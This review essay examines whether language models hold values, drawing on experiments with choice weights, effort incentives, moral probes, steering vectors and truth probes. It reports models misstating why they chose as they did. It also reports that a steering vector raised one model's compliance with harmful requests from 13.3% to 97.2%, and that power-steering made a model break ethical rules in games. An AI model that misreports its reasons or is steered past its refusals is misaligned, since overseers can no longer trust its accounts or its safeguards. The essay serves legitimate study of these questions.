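Models can also misreport why they made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Every pair involved a trade-off. In the prompt, they gave the model a goal, such as the best patient outcome after five years, and asked it to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

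For each model and subject, they used 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute:

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here d is the difference between the options on an attribute, from −2 to 2, and β is the attribute's weight. The attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice is the inferred driver. In this invented example, β₀ is 0:

| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Contribution towards A |
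|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | High | Medium | +1.2 |
| Safety | 1.0 | Medium | High | −1.0 |
| Durability | 0.7 | High | Low | +1.4 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | Medium | Medium | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.6, so the model should choose drug A about 83% of the time, and the inferred driver is durability.

Across four families of models, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the attribute inferred to have driven the choice only 61.0% of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant one in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

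Some of the disagreement comes from cases where the two largest contributions were similar. In the quarter of cases where they were closest, the named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Some may also come from ambiguity in "most important". In the example, a model that named efficacy would count as wrong, even though a one-level difference in efficacy affects its choices more than a one-level difference in any other attribute.

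Freedman and Toni therefore looked at 314 cases where the inferred driver differed from the attribute the model had named, and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. The inferred driver was usually the better guide to what affected the choice, though the named attribute often mattered too.

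This study links behaviour to belief through Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists in readily observed patterns of behaviour, and Freedman and Toni claim only that their models have a weak, local form of such belief. A mistaken report is evidence against self-report as a measure, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the priority, because a model might give great weight to durability without being able to report it.

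It is less clear that these priorities are values. The prompt already specified the goal, so the model may have weighted safety heavily only because it predicted that safer drugs lead to better outcomes. That would be a factual judgement, much like those Smolin and Wilder inferred from decisions about screening patients. Researchers could test this by telling the model that both drugs have the same expected patient outcome. If the model still favoured the safer drug, its choice would be harder to explain as a prediction about outcomes.

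### Whether favoured outcomes lead to better work

People usually try harder for things they care about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models do too. The models first chose between pairs of policies, and between saving people of different nationalities or religions, or animals of different species. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted an average of 94% of new choices.

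They then told each model that it was entering a writing competition and that, if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. The tasks were persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged pairs of texts without seeing the outcomes.

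Texts written for favoured outcomes won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason first, which the researchers tried on the essays. The models did no better work when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than when the competition had no stated outcome.

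This would mean little if the models couldn't improve their work or the judges couldn't tell. As a control, Zhou and Ackerman offered the same generically good outcome in every prompt, funding for a healthcare project at a children's hospital, and added a strong plea for maximum effort to half of the prompts. The texts with the plea won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. This shows that the models could do better and that the judges noticed, but it doesn't test whether a good outcome motivates models, because every prompt offered the same one.

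They also tested outcomes that training had probably taught the models to regard as harmful. After they removed refusals, texts written for these outcomes won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no stated outcome. So the models' work could depend on what the sponsor would fund.

There are several objections to using effort as a test of values:

- A plea for effort tells the model what the user wants, while an incentive leaves the model to decide. A model that writes a longer essay after the plea may only be following instructions, so the control doesn't show that it can try harder on its own initiative.
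- The example prompt in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiments, told the model to focus solely on the essay topic. A conscientious translator would arguably do equally good work whether the fee went to pandas or cockroaches, and a model might treat the sponsor as irrelevant for the same reason.
- Many low-ranked outcomes were still good. If extra effort costs a model nothing, it has as much reason to do its best to save a few cockroaches as to save 1,000 people.
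- The models may have realised that the competition was fictional, as one reader of the post suggested.
- The researchers didn't test people on the same tasks, so we don't know how much such incentives would improve human writing.

The results count against some of these objections more than others. If the models had been doing their best for every good outcome, a plea for effort shouldn't have improved their work so much, and they should have done better with a favoured outcome than with none. The reply to the reader points out that harmful outcomes affected the work in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning seldom expressed suspicion. But harmful outcomes may have triggered a partial refusal, which training could produce without making the model tend to work for what it favours in general. The post also mentions one exception to the null result. When the differences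 in utility were largest, the models did better work for favoured outcomes. These cases all involved policies, and the gap apparently arose because the models wrote worse texts for policies they ranked low.

This inference assumes that a genuine preference for an outcome motivates a model to bring it about. The null result is fairly good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as desires that generally drive performance. It is weaker evidence about whether the models accept these evaluations, even for an internalist, because any motivation might affect something other than the quality of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The null result would count against internalism only if other evidence showed that the models accepted these evaluations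 and had no motivation at all to act on them.

### Judging a patient responsible without denying care

A model can also decide against one of its own judgements because it accepts another moral principle. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B has a history of harmful behaviour, such as heavy drinking, and Patient A does not. Seven models answered both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 versions in all. The researchers compared these versions' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

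People and models gave almost the same average rating for Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But 67.6% of people chose to give the kidney to Patient A, compared with 9.4% of answers from reasoning models and 24.7% from the other models. Most model versions almost always chose to allocate the kidney at random. The preference for random allocation persisted when the researchers reworded that option, asked about allocation on its own, or changed the treatment to lung cancer care or a hip replacement.

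To see whether this is inconsistent, it helps to write out the argument for favouring Patient A:

1. Patient B is responsible for needing the kidney.
2. Patients who are responsible for their illness should have lower priority.
3. Therefore, the kidney should go to Patient A.

A model that accepts the first claim and rejects the conclusion is inconsistent only if it also accepts the second claim. The models apparently didn't, since they rated the unfairness of allocation based on behaviour at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people rated it at 3.9. This position is defensible, just as a paramedic can blame a drunk driver for a crash and still treat the injured in order of need.

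Hosseini and colleagues mostly agree. They describe the models as internally consistent and compare the models' position to egalitarian theories of justice. They examined reasoning from cases where a model rated Patient B highly responsible but chose at random. In most of these, the model acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside, citing fairness or equal treatment. They also call the gap a deficit in translating moral knowledge into action, but that description doesn't fit their evidence well, because a model that rejects the second claim has no reason to favour Patient A.

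One result complicates this defence. The non-reasoning models chose Patient A in 37.4% of cases when Patient B knew the risks of the behaviour, but in only 12.6% when Patient B had no access to that information. This difference is hard to justify if responsibility should never affect who gets treatment. However, the averages cover several models, and the second claim may fit some models' answers but not others'. A clearer inconsistency would be a single model whose answers call allocation based on responsibility unfair but whose allocations still depend on responsibility.

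The study assumes that someone who accepts a judgement of responsibility will apply it when resources are scarce. When a model doesn't, this is a reason to doubt the assumption before doubting that the model accepts the judgement. The model may simply reject the further moral claim that responsibility should affect who gets scarce resources. The researchers also prompted each model to simulate a study participant, so its answers may reflect that role rather than its own views. Choosing who gets an imaginary kidney is another moral judgement, so the experiment doesn't test motivation, and the gap between judgements and choices isn't evidence against internalism.

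*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* comes closer to testing what a model does. It used taboo acts that harm nobody but most people condemn. GPT-5, working as an agent that could carry out tasks, consistently condemned the acts but frequently helped with them when a user asked. It always refused in a control scenario where the user had an explicitly malicious purpose.

There could also be a defensible distinction between disapproving of an act and refusing to help with it. A librarian may disapprove of what a reader plans to do and still lend her the book. To rule this out, researchers could first ask the model whether it would be wrong to help. If it answered yes, then helped without hesitation when refusing would have been just as easy, an internalist would take that as evidence that the model doesn't accept that helping is wrong, but an externalist would not.

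## Evidence from internal representations of value

Researchers can train a probe on "right" and "wrong" just as they train one on "true" and "false". They can use an atlas to label a sentence about Tripoli, but to label a sentence about lying to an employer, they have to ask people or use a language model that learned from people's judgements. A probe that matches these labels perfectly may only have found a state that represents what people disapprove of. A vegetarian and a butcher can both know that most of their neighbours approve of eating meat, so a probe for that knowledge wouldn't distinguish between them.

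Truth probes have a version of this problem. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that these probes may track commonly held beliefs, or what is true from someone else's perspective. Researchers can use popular misconceptions to help check for this in factual cases, but they have no agreed list of moral misconceptions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) suggests getting definite labels by replacing a contested claim such as "torture is wrong" with a report that a particular person asserted it. People who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree about what the person said. This suits the paper's goal of getting honest predictions from an AI system. It doesn't help researchers find out whether a system accepts a moral claim, because the system could predict everyone's moral assertions without accepting any of them.

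### Detecting that a text is about morality

Many value probes are trained on labels other than "right" and "wrong". In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty). Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar lengths and topics. In a small base model, OLMo-2 1B, the six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The model therefore seems to represent the foundations as distinct but related. However, these labels don't train a probe to distinguish a kind act from a cruel one, since both are about care.

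The same problem affects a further experiment on 300 dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more pain. Probes distinguished the dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension, not a verdict that resolves it. However, the labels contained no verdicts, so the probes were not trained to detect one. Researchers could test for a verdict by labelling each dilemma with the side that a model later takes, then checking whether its activations predict that side before it answers.

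*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers 14 larger models and five of the foundations, leaving out liberty. To find a direction for care, for example, the researchers averaged a model's activations for short stories about breaches of care and subtracted the average for stories about other breaches, such as those of social conventions. The resulting vector distinguishes breaches of care from other kinds of wrongdoing, so it isn't a direction for wrongness in general.

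They then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, the vectors for all five foundations separated the relevant posts from the baseline, so pretraining alone is enough to produce these directions. The separation was fairly weak, with the two groups' scores at most 0.71 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a relevant post would outscore a baseline post about 69% of the time if both groups' scores follow normal curves of the same width. Truth probes often do much better, but Reddit posts are messier than sentences about capital cities, and the vectors came from a different kind of text.

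The researchers also used features from sparse autoencoders to locate the foundations in the network. In the Llama models, the features that best matched the foundation vectors were around layers 15 to 19. In Qwen2.5-7B, they were in the early and late layers. Some features were more specific than a whole foundation, such as separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress within care.

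### Whether changing the activations changes the answers

To test whether models use these directions, the researchers used steering, adding multiples of each vector to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about the five foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the target foundation rose steadily as they added more of the vector and fell as they subtracted it. They had chosen the layer for each model partly by how regular this response was, which makes the result a little less impressive. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology and other values, in ways that match known correlations in people.

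Decoding showed that the activations carry information about loyalty, and steering showed that this information can affect answers. It is less clear that the steered model values loyalty more. Adding the vector might instead make loyalty more prominent, so that the model agrees more readily with any statement about it. Reverse-worded items, such as "People make too much of loyalty", would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that valued loyalty more should reject them, while one that only agreed more readily should accept them.

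Posttraining made some models respond more strongly to steering and others less. Instruction-tuned Mistral-7B responded about 20 times as strongly as its base version, whereas instruction-tuned Qwen models responded a half to a quarter as strongly as theirs. Models seem to learn the concepts during pretraining, while posttraining affects how much those concepts influence their answers.

### Values with and without instructions

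If a model expresses a value only because a prompt tells it to, that is weak evidence that it accepts the value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal difference between prompted values and intrinsic values, which a model expresses without being told to. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence, power and tradition.

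Han and colleagues started with 26,334 queries from real conversations with chatbots. Models answered each query once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each condition, they subtracted the average activations for answers that didn't express the value from the average for answers that did. This produced an intrinsic vector, v, and a prompted vector, u, for every value.

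The two vectors for a value partly overlapped. To find out what each contributed alone, the researchers removed the overlap. For the intrinsic vector, what remains is:

v − [(v · u) / (u · u)] u

For example, if v is (3, 1) and u is (2, 4), then v · u is 10 and u · u is 20, so the remainder is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), which is at right angles to u.

They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all four kinds of vector and measured how much its scores for the target value rose. The table gives averages over ten values and five languages.

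| Vector | Multiple-choice questionnaire, six-point scale | Free-form answers, scored from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Without their overlap, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire and the intrinsic vector kept 27%. In free-form answers, both kept about half. The prompted vector's extra strength may therefore reflect a tendency to choose the expected option on a questionnaire more than the value itself.

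Han and colleagues also subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for each of ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions. They then steered models with the average difference while a system prompt encouraged compliance with harmful requests. On one set of requests, the success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. Steering with the same average difference also made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations. So part of what a value prompt adds is a general tendency to comply with prompts.

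The components that the vectors share seem to capture more of the meaning than the differences between them. Schwartz arranged his values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The shared components formed a roughly similar pattern, but the differences did not. But a model could learn this pattern from text about people without holding any of the values.

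### Acceptance or habit

Much of the intrinsic vector's effect comes from the part it shares with the prompted vector, so the evidence doesn't support treating the first as a marker of values the model accepts and the second as a marker of values it performs. A monitor that detected the shared part couldn't tell a default value from an assigned one. The part specific to the prompted vector could be more useful, because it might reveal that a model is expressing a value on instruction.

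"Intrinsic" here also means only that the value appeared without being requested in a system prompt, and the user's query could still have elicited it. If a user asks how to honour her grandparents' customs, almost any helpful answer will express respect for tradition. Some of the neurons specific to intrinsic expression seem to respond to the topic. For the value of achievement, they were active when the text mentioned personal projects, effort or overcoming setbacks.

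Some evidence suggests that the vectors affect a model's actions as well as what it says about values. In a benchmark of text-based games, steering towards power made a model seek power and break ethical rules more often, while steering towards benevolence had the opposite effect. However, a model performing a ruthless character would make the same moves, so the results show that the model uses the vectors when it acts, but not that it accepts the values they represent.

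Habit and acceptance should lead to different answers when a habit defeats its usual purpose. Suppose a user asks a model that normally encourages generosity whether to lend money to a friend who will gamble it away. A model with only a habit of praising generosity might recommend the loan, while one that accepts that the friend's welfare matters should recommend other help. In the second model, changing the strength of the benevolence vector should change how much weight it gives to the friend's welfare, not just how warmly it writes. Han and colleagues steered models on dilemmas in which values conflict, but they measured whether the answers expressed the target value more, which doesn't distinguish habit from acceptance.

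### One axis for values and facts

If moral judgements are ordinary beliefs, the same internal marker might indicate agreement with both moral and factual claims. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) report such a marker in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 value statements, such as one about whether abortion should be legal, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

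They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most across 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decisions. The method didn't need moral labels from people, because the direction came from the model's activations and they compared it with the model's own answers.

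The researchers found this direction using only value statements, but steering along it changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. Steering also changed which word the model chose from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not from neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

For comparison, the researchers found the main direction along which the model's activations varied when it judged factual claims about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b". The activations' scores for these claims along both directions had a correlation of 0.995. They conclude that the model represents "good" and "true" on a shared dimension, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis.

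The directions are less alike than the figure of 0.995 suggests. When the researchers compared the directions themselves, the similarity was 0.640. A small example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose the activations for four claims are (5, 0.5), (5, −0.5), (−5, 0.5) and (−5, −0.5), and the two directions are (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.77), which have a cosine of 0.64. The scores along the first direction are 5, 5, −5 and −5. Along the second, they are about 3.6, 2.8, −2.8 and −3.6. The correlation between the scores is 0.99, because both directions separate the first two claims from the last two. A similarity of 0.64 is still substantial in a space with thousands of dimensions, but judging values and judging facts could still differ considerably.

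Steering also affected factual answers and the reasoning before them. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards a wrong answer about alphabetical order, it claimed that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when steered towards "No" and their shared classification when steered towards "Yes". In other cases, the model reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning. This suggests that steering did not always change what the model accepted, since we would expect such a change to affect the reasoning as well as the answer.

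The axis tracked the models' answers more closely than it tracked the truth. This held for seven of the eight models tested on the alphabet questions. Gemma-2-9B answered only 51% of these questions correctly, and scores along the axis predicted its answers perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but predicted the correct answers much less well (AUROC 0.706). This makes the axis a better candidate for representing acceptance than a direction that only separates true from false. But the activations came from just before the model answered, so the axis might simply represent the answer the model was about to give.

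It might also represent a preference for positive words. The answers at the positive end were "support", "positive", "right" and "yes", and the effect on word pairs occurred in a prompt that contained no claim to agree with. A better test would ask whether breaking a promise for convenience is wrong and, as a separate question, whether it is acceptable. Steering towards assent should produce "yes" to both questions, while steering towards approval of the act should produce "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

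### Truth probes on moral verdicts

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether truth probes work on evaluative claims. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical truths, facts about fictional worlds and moral verdicts. For the moral verdicts, the prompt described an action and the model's reply was either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The labels came from an existing dataset of commonsense moral judgements, filtered to 4,000 short examples.

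Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and also worked well on the other four kinds. So a probe trained on facts about the world can usually distinguish a moral verdict that people accept from one they reject. This is some evidence that evaluative claims don't need an entirely separate marker.

The probes' transfer to fiction makes their transfer to ethics harder to interpret. The probes classify the statement that Frodo carried a ring to Mordor as true, though the model presumably doesn't believe this actually happened. They may therefore detect whether a statement is correct by the relevant standard, such as Tolkien's story or commonsense morality. A model could know commonsense morality, as it knows the story, without endorsing it.

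Probes trained on the five kinds of statement also did little better than chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise (AUROC of about 0.55). But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions represent truth in general and others only one kind of truth.

They found little evidence that models use the general directions. Steering the smaller Llama-3.1-8B along a general direction made it slightly worse at favouring correct answers to factual questions, while most of the specific directions made it slightly better. They didn't steer moral verdicts, so it is unknown whether the directions that transfer from facts to ethics affect moral answers.

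### Contested facts and contested values

That experiment used only moral verdicts that people generally accept. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested disputed factual and moral claims, but with a separate set of probes for each. They trained truth probes on 4,596 pairs of uncontroversial statements and applied them to 360 disputed factual claims, on topics such as climate change and election fraud. They trained morality probes on 4,000 pairs of actions, such as calling in sick honestly and lying about being sick, and applied them to 300 disputed actions, on topics such as abortion and gun ownership.

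Probes for truth and morality were tested on Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, as a liberal Democrat and as a conservative Republican. On uncontroversial items, the probes stayed accurate in every condition, though the accuracy of a truth probe built from sparse features fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. On disputed items, the scores shifted toward the persona's views. For factual claims that liberals typically endorse, the standard linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal one and below 50% with the conservative one. For actions that conservatives typically endorse, the three kinds of morality probe gave median probabilities of acceptability between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

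This suggests that how easily a persona moves a probe's score depends more on whether people disagree about a claim than on whether the claim is evaluative, since scores for settled facts and settled moral judgements both stayed stable. But the comparison between contested facts and contested values isn't fair, because the two sets of probes had different training data and the researchers never applied the truth probes to the moral items. The factual claims were also contested in a different sense. People argue about whether massive fraud decided an election, but there is evidence that can settle it.

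The scores may not show what the model or the persona accepts. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A conservative character is more likely to make a claim about election fraud, so a probe that tracks likelihood would score the claim higher even if neither the model nor the persona accepted it. Kozlowski and colleagues also read the activations just before the model replied, when they may already have reflected an upcoming reply that agreed.

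Their other results show that a persona changes which things the model associates with goodness. Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" in the activations were also closer to "good" (correlation 0.75). Under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79), and with no persona there was almost no relationship (0.02). The associations also affected the model's output. Steering along one axis changed the model's ratings on others, and each persona's own associations best predicted the pattern of changes. These associations may be the persona's values, or the model's knowledge of how such a person evaluates things.

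### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have applied a single truth probe to settled and contested claims of both kinds. To do this, researchers would train the probe only on settled facts and then test it on all four groups. Contested claims have no agreed labels, so researchers could use the model's own answers as labels and keep only the questions it answers the same way every time, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with factual questions. They would also have to match the groups for wording, negation and how consistently the model answers.

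The table gives invented AUROCs for two possible outcomes:

| Claims | If disagreement causes the difficulty | If evaluation causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, non-evaluative | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Contested, non-evaluative | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Settled, evaluative | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Contested, evaluative | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Ying and colleagues' results on settled moral verdicts count against the second outcome. The first outcome would itself be ambiguous, because a probe that tracked popular opinion would also do well on settled claims and badly on contested ones.

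A high score for all four groups would show that one direction separates the answers a model gives from those it rejects, for values as well as facts. To find out what attitude the direction represents, researchers would have to shift the activations, for example so that "Breaking a promise for convenience is wrong" scores as false. If this changes only the model's forecast of how people would answer a survey, the direction probably represents public opinion. If the forecast stays the same but the model changes its verdicts on similar cases and its advice to users, that is better evidence that the model had accepted the claim. An internalist would also want to see the model become more willing to break its own commitments.
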